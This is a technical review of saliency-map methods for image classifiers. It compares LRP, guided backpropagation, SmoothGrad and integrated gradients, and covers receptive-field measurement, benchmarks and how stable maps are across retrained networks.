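LRP starts with the score at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, down to the pixels. Write aⱼ for the activation of a lower unit and wⱼₖ for its weight to a higher unit k. Its contribution to unit k is zⱼₖ = aⱼ·wⱼₖ. Under the basic rule, unit j receives the relevance

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) · Rₖ,

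where the inner sum runs over all the inputs i to unit k. A unit that supplied a third of k's input gets a third of k's relevance. The fractions for each k add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance and the pixel values add up to the score. Biases break this exact conservation, because they take a share that belongs to no input.

The basic rule has a weakness when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, since it then divides by a number close to zero. A common alternative treats the two signs separately:

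Rⱼ = Σₖ [(1 + β) · zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁻] · Rₖ.

Here z⁺ keeps the positive contributions and z⁻ the negative ones. With β = 0, only positive contributions receive relevance.

In the hand-worked network with object pixel o, background pixel b and opposing detail p, the four hidden units contribute 3, 1, −1 and −2 to a score of 1. The basic rule gives the pixels (3, 0, −2), the same as the plain gradient. Setting β to 0 divides the score between the two positive contributions in the ratio 3 to 1 and gives the map (0.75, 0.25, 0). This is the guided map (3, 1, 0) divided by four, with the same false mark on the background. Setting β to 1 at the output layer reduces the mark to 0.17.

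Conserving total relevance does not ensure that LRP assigns it to the right pixels. The version of LRP that scored highest on the benchmark uses β = 0 in every hidden layer and discards negative evidence much as guided backpropagation does.

### Does LRP avoid shattering?

In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues prove that applying LRP's basic rule in every layer of a ReLU network without biases gives exactly the gradient times the input. So if the gradient jumps between two similar images, the LRP map does too. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that LRP does not suffer from gradient shattering because it does not rely on gradients, which is wrong for the basic rule.

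The argument is better for β = 0. Write each unit's relevance as its activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖ·cₖ, and let wⱼₖ⁺ be the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The factors then follow a rule much like the chain rule:

- plain gradient: cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · 1(aₖ > 0) · cₖ
- LRP with β = 0: cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ · (aₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺) · cₖ

LRP replaces the 0-or-1 forward gate with the ratio of the unit's activation to its positive input. Suppose a unit receives 10 from its positive inputs and −9.9 from its negative ones. Its activation is 0.1, so the forward gate is 1 and the LRP ratio is 0.01. If the negative input changes to −10.1, the unit switches off, and the gate drops from 1 to 0 while the ratio only drops from 0.01 to 0. Samek and colleagues therefore describe LRP of this general kind as a smoothed version of the chain rule. They also compare its preference for positive contributions with DeconvNet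 and guided backpropagation.

A unit that barely responds to the grey surface passes the signal at full strength under guided backpropagation but passes very little under LRP. This difference may explain the benchmark results better than conservation does, though Arras and colleagues did not test it. They found that a slightly stabilised form of the basic rule performed very poorly when used in all layers, so sharing out the score does not by itself produce maps that highlight the relevant object.

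LRP's maps also look smoother by a rough measure, their average size as JPEG files. Samek and colleagues, who used a mixture of LRP rules, reported 1,828 bytes for LRP on VGG-16, about a third of the size for integrated gradients, and 2,928 bytes on ResNet-50, about half the size for integrated gradients. Smaller files don't show that the maps are faithful.

The newest theoretical argument is in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025), which proves that with β = 0, LRP values are never negative and add up to at most the starting relevance, however large the network's weights are. The corresponding bound for the gradient is multiplied by the size of the weights at each layer. For β above 0, the LRP bound still does not depend on the weights, but it grows quickly with depth. With β = 1 and twelve layers, it allows a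 range of about 12.6 million times the starting relevance. None of these bounds limits how much neighbouring pixels differ. Binder and colleagues also use the independence from the weights to explain why randomising a network from the top down changes LRP maps so little. They consider this a form of robustness, but the same behaviour counts against guided backpropagation in the randomisation tests.

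### Evidence from other benchmarks

Samek is a co-author of both the benchmark and the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. This does not make the scores wrong, and the design is open to inspection, but some of its choices affect the ranking. Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the same questions they used to score it. Integrated gradients depended heavily on this tuning, and both its scores fell to 0.27 when the reference image was black instead of the average colour. The method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the reference. The average colour is close to the grey of the surface, so using it as the reference gives the background almost no attribution, whatever the gradient there. LRP also had several variants to choose from, but the untuned version, with β = 0 in every layer, still scored 0.80 for mass and 0.69 for rank, so tuning does not explain LRP's lead over guided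 backpropagation.

*Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs* (2017) tested how well several methods, including guided backpropagation, could recover a known pattern from synthetic images. Half of its 10,000 images of blurred noise contained the pattern, which stood for the effects of a disease and had two subtypes. Guided backpropagation's maps had a normalised correlation of 0.14 with the true pattern, where 1 would be a perfect match, and integrated gradients did about as well. This result is much worse for guided backpropagation than the CLEVR-XAI result. However, a classifier needs only enough of the pattern to tell the two groups apart, so a map that faithfully showed just the part it used would score badly here.

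*AttributionLab* avoids that problem by setting the network's weights by hand. In one of its tasks, each image contains four coloured patches, and the correct answer is the colour with the most pixels. The true map is 1 on that colour, −1 on the other colours and 0 on the background. Zhang and colleagues found that LRP and integrated gradients came close to the best possible score in their controlled tests. A map of positive evidence alone could not match the negative values in this task, so the result supports LRP in general more than it supports the β = 0 rule.

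*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) shows that how well a method scores depends heavily on what is taken as the truth. Its synthetic data include the exact contribution of each input to the output. In one example, the basic LRP rule and the gradient times the input correlated with these contributions at 0.8 or better, while the plain gradient reached only 0.03 because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. With β = 0, LRP gave every input the sign of the prediction, so it no longer distinguished inputs that supported the prediction from those that opposed it.

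Rankings also change with the kind of image. *Soft-CAM* (2025), a medical imaging paper, cites studies in which guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did consistently well on retinal images, while Grad-CAM located findings well on chest X-rays. In CLEVR-XAI, Grad-CAM came last, with a mass accuracy of 0.09. The network's last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 positions, so a typical target is only slightly larger than one cell of the Grad-CAM map.

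### Brain scans without a true mask

Real medical images usually lack a mask of what the network used. In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) compared LRP with guided backpropagation on MRI scans of 193 people with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy controls. Their network classified the test scans with 87.96% accuracy. They mostly used LRP with β = 0 and always explained the network's score for Alzheimer's disease.

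LRP's maps showed much more relevance in patients than in controls, while the guided maps were similar in both groups. Böhle and colleagues take this as a sign that LRP is more specific to the disease, but much of the difference follows from conservation, meaning that the values in an LRP map add up to roughly the score. A healthy person's Alzheimer's score was typically between 0 and 0.5, so a control's map would be fainter even if it had the same shape as a patient's.

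The guided maps were strongest for people whom the network misclassified. This too may come from the scale of the output. If the backward pass starts from a probability p, the whole map is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Uncertain cases then have brighter maps, however large an area the maps mark. Böhle and colleagues also describe the marked areas in these cases as very broadly distributed, but they give no measurement of the spread.

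Their most interesting result concerns the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus had more LRP relevance there, with a correlation of −0.560. The correlation for guided backpropagation was 0.096, which is compatible with chance. So LRP relevance varies with a known sign of the disease from patient to patient. This doesn't show that the guided map is wrong, though. In a linear model that classifies patients by hippocampal volume, the contribution changes with the volume but the derivative is the same for everyone, so a correct sensitivity map would have no correlation with volume.

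Böhle and colleagues chose guided backpropagation for comparison partly because it gives "more focused heatmaps" than the plain gradient, which is the reverse of the usual complaint. They cite Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, who say so when they introduce the method but do not measure focus directly. Their figures for individual brain areas allow a partial check. Adding up the four areas with the most relevance gives these shares of each average map's total:

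| | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Controls | 20.2% | 17.7% |

By this measure, the guided maps were about as concentrated as the plain gradient maps in patients and less concentrated in controls. Guided maps may still look sharper within each area, but these sums would not show that. Because the maps were averaged over people, we also can't see how focused each person's map was.

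A more focused map is not necessarily better. Rieke and colleagues found that covering parts of the scan and observing how the output changes gave much more concentrated maps than either gradient method. They point out that this approach misses widely distributed patterns because the patch can never cover the whole pattern. *Understanding 3D CNN Behavior for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis from Brain PET Scan* (2019) reports the same contrast on another type of scan and gives the same reason.

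### What can still be tested

Without a mask, one can still check whether a map ranks pixels in a useful order. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced small patches of an image with random values, starting with the patches that a map ranked highest, and measured how fast the class score fell. LRP did best on three collections of photographs, followed by DeconvNet and then the plain gradient, which did worse than a random order on one of them. The study did not include guided backpropagation. The test uses only the order of the patches, so two maps that rank them identically get the same result even if they place very different shares of their saliency on the background. The altered images also look unlike any in the training set, which may affect the scores.

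An outline drawn by an expert does not establish which parts of an image a network uses. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. The missing strokes on its left distinguish it from an 8, so the evidence includes empty paper that an outline of the digit would leave out. A doctor's outline of the hippocampus would show where the disease is visible, but the network may use something else. In the Alzheimer's studies, one can therefore measure how widely a map spreads and whether two methods agree, but not whether the spread is too wide.

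Rieke and colleagues suggested using simulated data. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) does this by adding artificial lesions to real brain scans, so that the relevant pixels are known while the rest of the image stays realistic. Networks that classified the scans better also had maps that matched the lesions better. A badly placed map can therefore result from a poorly trained network rather than from the method that produced it, so a fair comparison of spatial extent has to apply every method to the same well-trained network.

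## The region of the image that drives a single unit

A class score usually depends on the whole image, so it is hard to say how far its saliency map should reach. The extent is easier to judge for a unit in a convolutional layer, because only a limited patch of the image, called the unit's theoretical receptive field, connects to it. The widths and strides of the filters determine the size of this patch. A pixel outside the patch has no path to the unit, so every backward rule gives it zero. A guided backpropagation map can therefore be too broad only within the patch.

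Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that most of the patch usually has very little influence. They call the part with a non-negligible effect the effective receptive field, but *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses the term for the whole connected patch.

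### Counting the paths to a unit

Central pixels matter more because they have more paths to the unit. With a single row of pixels and filters three pixels wide, a unit in the first layer receives input from three pixels, each by one path. A unit in the second layer receives input from five pixels, which have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. The leftmost pixel's only path runs through the left weight of both filters. The central pixel's three paths run through the central weight of both filters, the left weight and then the right, or the right weight and then the left.

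After nine layers, the connected region is 19 pixels wide. The outermost pixel at each edge still has one path to the unit, the next pixel in has 9, the one after that has 45, and the central pixel has 3,139.

Luo and colleagues proved that these counts approach a bell curve as the number of layers grows. With n layers of equally weighted filters of width k, the curve has a standard deviation of

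√(n(k² − 1)/12),

which is √6, or about 2.4 pixels, for nine layers of width 3. With 36 layers, the connected region is 73 pixels wide, almost four times as wide as before, but the standard deviation only doubles to 4.9. The effective field grows with the square root of depth, so it takes up a smaller and smaller share of the theoretical one.

Their simulations roughly confirmed this, with the measured size growing as depth to the power 0.56 rather than the predicted 0.5. They counted a pixel as part of the field if its value exceeded 4.55% of the value at the centre, and described this cutoff as two standard deviations. A bell curve falls to that level at about 2.5 standard deviations, so the measured sizes are about a quarter larger than the description implies.

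Training widens the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network to label every part of a street scene. Its top convolutional units had a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels. Their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards, which is still only about 7% of the theoretical field's area.

### What cancellation does to the profile

The path counts give the shape of the gradient only if all paths contribute with the same sign. Luo and colleagues also analysed random weights with mean zero. In that case, the gradient at each pixel averages to zero over many random networks. Its variance is proportional to the number of paths, so its typical magnitude is proportional to the square root of that number.

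This makes the profile wider. The central pixel's 3,139 paths mostly cancel, leaving a typical sum of about 56 times the size of one path, while the outermost pixel has only one path, so nothing cancels. The edge therefore rises from 1/3,139 of the centre's value to 1/56. Taking the square root of a bell curve multiplies its standard deviation by √2, which would give about 3.5 pixels here, but the exact path counts give 3.3.

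| Measure, nine layers of width 3 | All paths add with the same sign | Signs are random |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.4 pixels | 3.3 pixels |
| Radius that holds 90% of the total | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Pixels above half the maximum | 5 | 9 |
| Pixels above 4.55% of the maximum | 13 | 17 |
| Pixels above 1% of the maximum | 15 | 19 |

Removing cancellation thus narrows the profile on every measure. It had the opposite effect in the four-unit example because the signals there cancelled exactly, and only in the background. Here they cancel by chance, which weakens the centre most. Whether the sign filter broadens or narrows a map therefore depends on where the signals would have cancelled.

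Guided backpropagation only partly fits the same-sign case. It removes negative signals but not negative weights, so signals can still cancel when the next layer adds them. In a network with many channels and random weights that are independent of its gates, the sign filter removes, on average, half of the squared signal at every position. This weakens the signal without changing its spread, so guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both have the wider profile.

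In a real network, the gates depend on the weights. Open gates select filters that match the input, which is also why guided backpropagation partly recovers the image. Signals through matching filters tend to add up, which moves the guided map towards the narrower profile, but the path count does not determine how far. The 2.4 pixels are therefore a limiting case rather than a prediction for guided maps.

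### Measuring the field by occlusion

One can also find a unit's field without a backward pass, by covering small parts of the image and recording how much the unit's response changes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for two AlexNet networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on photographs of scenes. For each unit, they took the images that excited it most and moved a random 11 by 11 patch across each image in steps of three pixels, making about 5,000 altered copies per image. They lined up the resulting maps on the unit's position and averaged them.

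The results for the ImageNet network, with fields treated as squares, were:

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured width | Share of the theoretical area |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.9 | 89% |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 36.7 | 30% |
| Third convolutional layer | 99 | 51.1 | 27% |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 131 | 60.4 | 21% |
| Last pooling layer | 195 | 70.3 | 13% |

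The scene network's widths were within two pixels of these. The falling share, measured without gradients, supports Luo and colleagues' account. The first row is the least informative, because an 11-pixel patch is too coarse to show much detail in a 19-pixel field.

A larger occluder blurs the map more, because the response changes whenever any part of the occluder covers a relevant pixel. Crediting that change to every pixel under the occluder blurs the map a second time. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026), which estimates receptive fields in a model of visual cortex, fades each spot towards the local average brightness instead of pasting in noise, to avoid adding sharp edges. But it then spreads each measured change over the same soft-edged spot, which has a standard deviation of 4 pixels. If the effects of small changes add up,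 the two blurs together have a standard deviation of about 5.7 pixels.

### Guided maps as reference fields

Fu's (2023) master's thesis in bioengineering, *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used guided backpropagation as the standard for judging other methods. Neuroscientists often locate a visual neuron's receptive field by showing an animal bars of light. To find out whether this still works for neurons that respond to complicated patterns, Fu tested it on artificial networks, where a reference map is available.

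Fu used trained versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. For every unit, Fu searched 50,000 ImageNet images for the 100 patches that produced the highest response, with at most one patch per image. Each patch was as large as the unit's theoretical receptive field. Fu ran guided backpropagation from the unit to each patch, averaged the three colour channels, took the absolute value at every pixel, and averaged the 100 maps. The 100 patches with the lowest responses gave a separate map of the region that suppresses the unit.

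Bars located the fields reasonably well in AlexNet's second convolutional layer. The horizontal centres of the bar maps and guided maps correlated at 0.81 for the excitatory regions and 0.56 for the suppressive ones. The agreement fell in deeper layers, where the guided fields mostly stayed near the middle of the patch while the bar fields varied more in position. This is probably because bars excite these units weakly. The best black or white bar usually produced less than half the average response to the ten best natural patches.

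Fu then questioned the reference, because so many guided maps in AlexNet's third to fifth layers were plain, centred bell shapes. To check it, Fu made occlusion maps using squares of random noise one tenth as wide as the theoretical field. An early version of the code credited the whole square, until Fu's supervisor, Wyeth Bair, pointed out that this blurred the map. The later version credits only the square's centre (Fu, 2022, *occluder discrepancy*).

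The thesis plots the correlation between the guided and occlusion maps for each layer and describes the result as "almost perfect agreement". This is good evidence that the centred bell shapes are not an artefact of the backward rule, but much weaker evidence about their size. For example, the two profiles in the path calculation have a correlation of 0.97 across the 19 pixels, although one is a third wider. Fu also smoothed the maps before comparing them and warned that large areas near zero push the correlation up. Comparing the radius that holds 90% of each map's total would have tested the extent more directly.

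Fu lists gradient ascent as another reference method. It starts from one of a unit's ten best patches and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the response. The map shows the size of the total change at each pixel. The thesis gives no figure for how well these maps agree with the guided ones. *DeepDream at the Neuron Level* (2023), a related project by Fu, compared gradient ascent from a blank image with gradient ascent from the best patch. The results matched perfectly in AlexNet's first layer, as they must for a purely linear filter, but the correlation fell sharply in deeper layers. Because the result there depends so much on the starting image, gradient ascent can't establish how large a deep unit's field is.

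### How the sign filter can make a field too small

Fu warns that removing negative gradients at every ReLU risks underestimating the effective receptive field. A small example shows how. Take seven pixels in a row, each read by its own active hidden unit, and let the unit under study add up the hidden units with weights of

−1, −1, 2, 4, 2, −1, −1.

The unit responds to light in the centre, and light on either side suppresses it. The plain gradient has magnitudes of (1, 1, 2, 4, 2, 1, 1), so the field is seven pixels wide. Guided backpropagation gives (0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0), which makes the field appear three pixels wide even though the four outer pixels also affect the unit.

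Trained networks contain units like this. Fu describes one in AlexNet's second layer that responds to a bright spot on the left of its field and is suppressed by objects in the middle. A map of what excites the unit would show the left side and leave out the middle.

Fu's separate suppressive maps partly solve the problem. In the seven-pixel example, starting the backward pass from −1 instead of 1 reverses all the signs, so the filter keeps the four outer pixels and removes the three central ones. Adding the two maps restores the full field. In a deeper network the sum can still miss pixels, because a signal that passes the first filter may be made negative by another weight in a lower layer and removed there.

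Occlusion measures any change in the response, up or down, so Fu compared it with the sum of the excitatory and suppressive guided maps. Their close agreement therefore doesn't show that the excitatory map alone covers the whole field. An ordinary guided map for a class score corresponds to the excitatory map, since its backward pass starts from a positive value and it doesn't include a suppressive map.

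Fu's argument that underestimation is a risk is sound for any unit with a suppressive surround, but the thesis doesn't measure how much of the field a typical unit loses. It doesn't compare the width of the excitatory guided map with that of a plain gradient or occlusion map for the same unit and patches.

### Absolute values, averaging and thresholds

The reported size of a field also depends on how one turns 100 signed colour maps into a single picture.

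Fu averages the colour channels before taking absolute values. If a pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue are 3, −3 and 0, they average to zero and the pixel disappears, even though the unit responds strongly to red against green. The *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes"* describes the more usual order, which takes absolute values first and keeps the largest, as Simonyan and colleagues did. That would give the pixel the value 3. Fu's order can therefore shrink the fields of colour-sensitive units, in addition to anything the sign filter removes.

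Taking absolute values before averaging over patches has the opposite effect and widens the map, because faint, inconsistent signals at the edge of the field no longer cancel. Suppose a pixel near the edge has a derivative that varies randomly around zero from patch to patch, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 signed values would typically be about 0.1, but the average of their magnitudes is about 0.8. Squaring the values instead would narrow the map. In the path calculation, squaring the random-sign profile recovers the path counts and reduces the standard deviation from 3.3 pixels to 2.4, as much as removing all the cancellation does.

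Averaging over patches also widens the map when the important feature's position varies between patches. If each map is a spot with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and their centres are scattered with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the average has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. The average map shows where the unit can respond across many images, which may be a much larger region than it used in any single image. Averaging can also hide gaps in the individual maps, because different patches fill in different parts of the field.

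The threshold matters just as much. In the path calculation, the random-sign profile has 80% more pixels above half the maximum than the same-sign profile, but only 27% more above 1% of the maximum. At the 1% threshold, the random-sign profile fills the entire connected region, so the measured field is as large as the theoretical one.

Fu measured sparsity as the share of pixels in a guided map with values below 0.01. In AlexNet, sparsity rose sharply at the third convolutional layer in both the excitatory and the suppressive maps. Fu concludes that the effective field is concentrated in specific parts of the theoretical field. That agrees with the occlusion results of Zhou and colleagues, but some of the rise comes from the larger theoretical field, which is 51 pixels wide in the second layer and 99 in the third, nearly four times the area. A region of 1,500 pixels would fill 58% of the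 second layer's field and 15% of the third's, so sparsity would rise from 42% to 85% without any change in the region.

The scale of the maps may also contribute to the jump in sparsity at the third layer. Fu's (2022) script for combining the maps, *backprop_sum_script.py*, divides each map by its maximum, adds up the 100 maps, and divides the sum by the number of units in the layer. AlexNet has 192 units in the second layer and 384 in the third. If the threshold of 0.01 was applied on this scale, a pixel had to average 1.9% of the maximum to count in the second layer and 3.8% in the third, so the cutoff would have doubled between the two layers. Setting the threshold as a share of each map's own maximum would avoid this.

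The path count predicts a centred bell shape even for random weights, so the shape alone is weak evidence of what a unit has learned. An untrained network would be a useful comparison. Fu's script includes a setting for an untrained AlexNet, but the thesis does not report those maps. If they were as wide as the trained network's maps, the measured extent would mostly reflect how the layers are connected.

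## Averaging gradients over noisy inputs and retrained networks

Fu's receptive-field maps were averages over 100 different patches. In *SmoothGrad*, Daniel Smilkov and colleagues at Google averaged over noisy copies of a single image to remove the speckle from its saliency map. They attributed the speckle to sharp fluctuations in the derivative, which ordinary training does nothing to smooth. If they are right, the value at a pixel depends on which side of many small jumps in the derivative the image happens to lie.

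Their evidence was a plot of one pixel's derivatives as the input moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with slight noise added (a standard deviation of 0.01). A person could not tell the images apart and the network classified all of them correctly, but the derivatives changed a lot, even relative to the largest derivative in the map. Such changes would produce speckle if they were largely unrelated at neighbouring pixels.

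### The averaging formula

Let g(x) be the plain gradient map of image x. SmoothGrad adds independent Gaussian noise zₖ to every pixel, computes the map of each noisy copy, and averages the n results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ g(x + zₖ).

Smilkov and colleagues found that a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the image's range of pixel values usually worked best, though the ideal level differed between images. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. The random error shrinks as 1/√n, so 50 copies reduce it about sevenfold and 100 copies only tenfold. These settings are still common; for example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) used 10% noise and 50 copies.

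Smilkov and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with other methods by eye, using 200 images and the Inception v3 network. SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than plain gradient maps. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps on some images but failed on others, especially those with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. Guided backpropagation also seemed the worst at separating two objects in one image. Smilkov and colleagues left the reason open, and Nie and colleagues later supplied one in their work on image recovery.

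They also combined the two methods by computing a guided map for each noisy copy and averaging the maps. The result looked more coherent than a single guided map, but they did not measure where the marks fell. Adding noise to the training images also made maps cleaner, and combining this with averaging worked best. They cautioned that averaging might help for a reason other than the one they proposed, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

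### Why the average is an exact gradient

The earlier example of a jumping gradient, written here with one input, also shows what averaging does:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1).

The function's slope drops from 1 to −2 at x = 1. With added noise of standard deviation 0.1, 46% of the noisy copies of the input x = 0.99 fall past the kink, so the average slope there is 0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × (−2) = −0.38. At x = 1.01, it is −0.62. Averaging therefore reduces the change in slope between these two points from 3 to 0.24.

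If the kinks are close together, averaging recovers the trend. Suppose the slope alternates between 3 and −1 every 0.01 units. The plain gradient is always one of those two numbers, but averaging over the same noise gives almost exactly 1, the function's overall slope.

The averaged slope is also the slope of another function, F(x), the average of f(x + z) over the noise. Raising x by a small amount raises every noisy copy by the same amount, so the slope of F is the average of the slopes of f at the noisy copies. The kinks in f don't affect this average, because a noisy copy lands exactly on one with probability zero. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves the same result for functions of many inputs. With unlimited copies, SmoothGrad is therefore the plain gradient map of a smoothed version of the network.

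The proof requires f itself to have no jumps. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmoothHess* that the second derivative fails this condition. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and averages to zero, even though the smoothed function is curved.

A related identity, Stein's lemma, gives the smoothed gradient as the average of z · f(x + z)/σ². One could therefore compute a SmoothGrad map without a backward pass, from the covariance between the noise at each pixel and the score. A pixel that never influences the score gets an average of zero. An averaged guided map is not guaranteed to be zero at such a pixel, because a guided map is not the derivative of the score.

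Torop and colleagues also tested how well each gradient predicts the class scores of slightly altered images. On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient's mean squared error was 0.30 at a distance of 0.25 from the original image and 5.0 at a distance of 1. SmoothGrad's errors were 0.013 and 0.49. This is good evidence that the plain gradient often describes a trained network's behaviour only for inputs very close to the original image.

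However, the noise in that test was much weaker than usual. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a distance of 1 means a typical change of 0.018 per value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 10% noise on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels moves nearly every copy a distance of about 39. SmoothGrad then averages over images that all differ considerably from the original. Some are not valid images, since noise can push a white pixel above the maximum value. In *AdaptGrad*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) trace some of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range copies.

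Running 50 backward passes is also slow. In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) compute expected derivatives layer by layer, which is over a hundred times faster than sampling whole maps. For a ReLU, the expected derivative is the probability that its input is positive after noise is added. At x = 0.99 in the example above, the second ReLU would pass 0.46 of the signal instead of nothing.

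### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages over the straight line from the reference image x′ to the real image x, instead of over a cloud of noise:

IG(x) = (x − x′) · average of g(x′ + α(x − x′)) for α from 0 to 1.

The resulting values add up to the difference in score between the two images. The method is mainly meant to deal with saturation. In Shrikumar and colleagues' example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), the plain gradient is zero when both inputs equal 1. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) for the first half and zero for the second. Integrated gradients therefore gives (0.5, 0.5), which adds up to the rise in y from 0 to 1.

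It is less effective against jumps, because it smooths only along the line from the reference to the input. For max(x₁, x₂) with a reference of (0, 0), the result at (1, 0.99) is (1, 0), because x₁ is the larger input all along the line. At (0.99, 1) the result is (0, 1). All the importance switches from one input to the other, just as with the plain gradient. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives about (0.53, 0.47) at the first point and (0.47, 0.53) at the second.

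### Maps from retrained networks

Retraining a network can also change its saliency maps. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of each network that differed only in their random initial weights and the random choices made during training, and compared the copies' maps of the same images. They were concerned about research that uses a classifier to learn about the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop. Such findings should not depend on the random seed used for training.

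They measured agreement with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the overall size of the average map divided by the overall size of the standard deviation around it. Maps with nothing in common would still score about 0.18, because the average of 30 random maps is not exactly zero. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Imagenette: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
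|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

A ratio of 0.44 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.16 between the maps of two networks, and 0.59 to about 0.26. In some hand-picked cases, such as a photograph of a golf ball, one network's map marked a region that hardly overlapped with the average.

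Most of this variation remained with SmoothGrad. Woerl and colleagues applied it to integrated gradients, so the row above is the fair comparison. The added noise helped on CIFAR-10, most clearly for ResNet101, but not on Imagenette, where the ratio for ResNet101 fell from 0.58 to 0.47. The rows use different samples of images, with only 50 images for SmoothGrad, so small differences mean little.

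That result makes sense if the networks have learned different functions, because averaging over noisy inputs smooths each function but does not make two functions alike. Woerl and colleagues also found that replacing the ReLUs of VGG19 with a smooth activation function made no qualitative difference, so kinks are not the main cause of the disagreement. On a simpler set of clothing images, the ratio fell with depth and rose with width, and adding ReLUs or max-pooling caused the largest drop. Giving every ResNet18 the same initial weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training examples matters as well.

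The proposed remedy is to average the maps of many networks. With n networks, the noise falls as 1/√n, so averaging 30 improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times and raises even a ratio of 0.44 to about 2.4. The average map is the exact gradient of the networks' average score, by the same reasoning as for noisy inputs. But it doesn't explain any single network. A hospital that wants to know why its classifier made a mistake needs that classifier's map, including the parts that no other network would share.

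Averaging over networks can also make a saliency map cover more of the image. Woerl and colleagues attribute part of the variation to networks relying on different features of the same class. If one network uses a bird's beak, another its wing and a third its tail, the averaged map highlights all three, although each network relies on only one.

They did not test guided backpropagation. It might well score highly, because its maps partly copy the image, and the image is the same for every network. An edge detector that ignored the network would have no noise. Agreement between networks is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the map depends on what the network learned.

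### Stability and fidelity

Even though SmoothGrad cannot make two networks alike, it can make their maps somewhat more similar. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, give a theoretical reason. They define the stability error as the worst expected change in a map when one training example changes, and prove an upper limit for the plain gradient. The limit for SmoothGrad is the same expression multiplied by

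(K/σ)^(1/(βc + 1)),

where K depends on the network's weights, β on how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change, and c on the size of the training steps. More noise lowers the limit, but slowly. If βc = 1, doubling the noise reduces it by 29%. These are upper limits, so they do not by themselves prove that the actual error falls.

Smoothing reduces fidelity, meaning closeness to the original gradient. Ye and Farnia bound the distance between the smoothed and original maps by a constant times σ√m, where σ is the noise level and m is the number of input values, so doubling the noise doubles the bound. For an individual ReLU network, no such bound can hold at every image. Just below the kink in the one-input example, the plain slope is 1 but the averaged slope is close to −0.5, however small the noise.

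They then trained two ResNet50 networks on separate halves of ImageNet, with 500,000 images each, and compared the 500 strongest pixels in each pair of maps. The overlap is the number of shared pixels divided by the number that appear in either set. Smoothing with 15% noise and 100 copies raised the overlap from 0.061 to 0.122 for the plain gradient, which means the maps shared roughly 58 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and 109 after. For integrated gradients, the overlap rose from 0.085 to 0.163. Smoothing also helped in most comparisons between different architectures.

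Ye and Farnia also report the distances between maps, but these overlaps are better evidence, because averaging shrinks the values in both maps and so reduces the distance between them even if their patterns agree no better. Although the overlap doubled, almost four fifths of the strongest pixels still differed.

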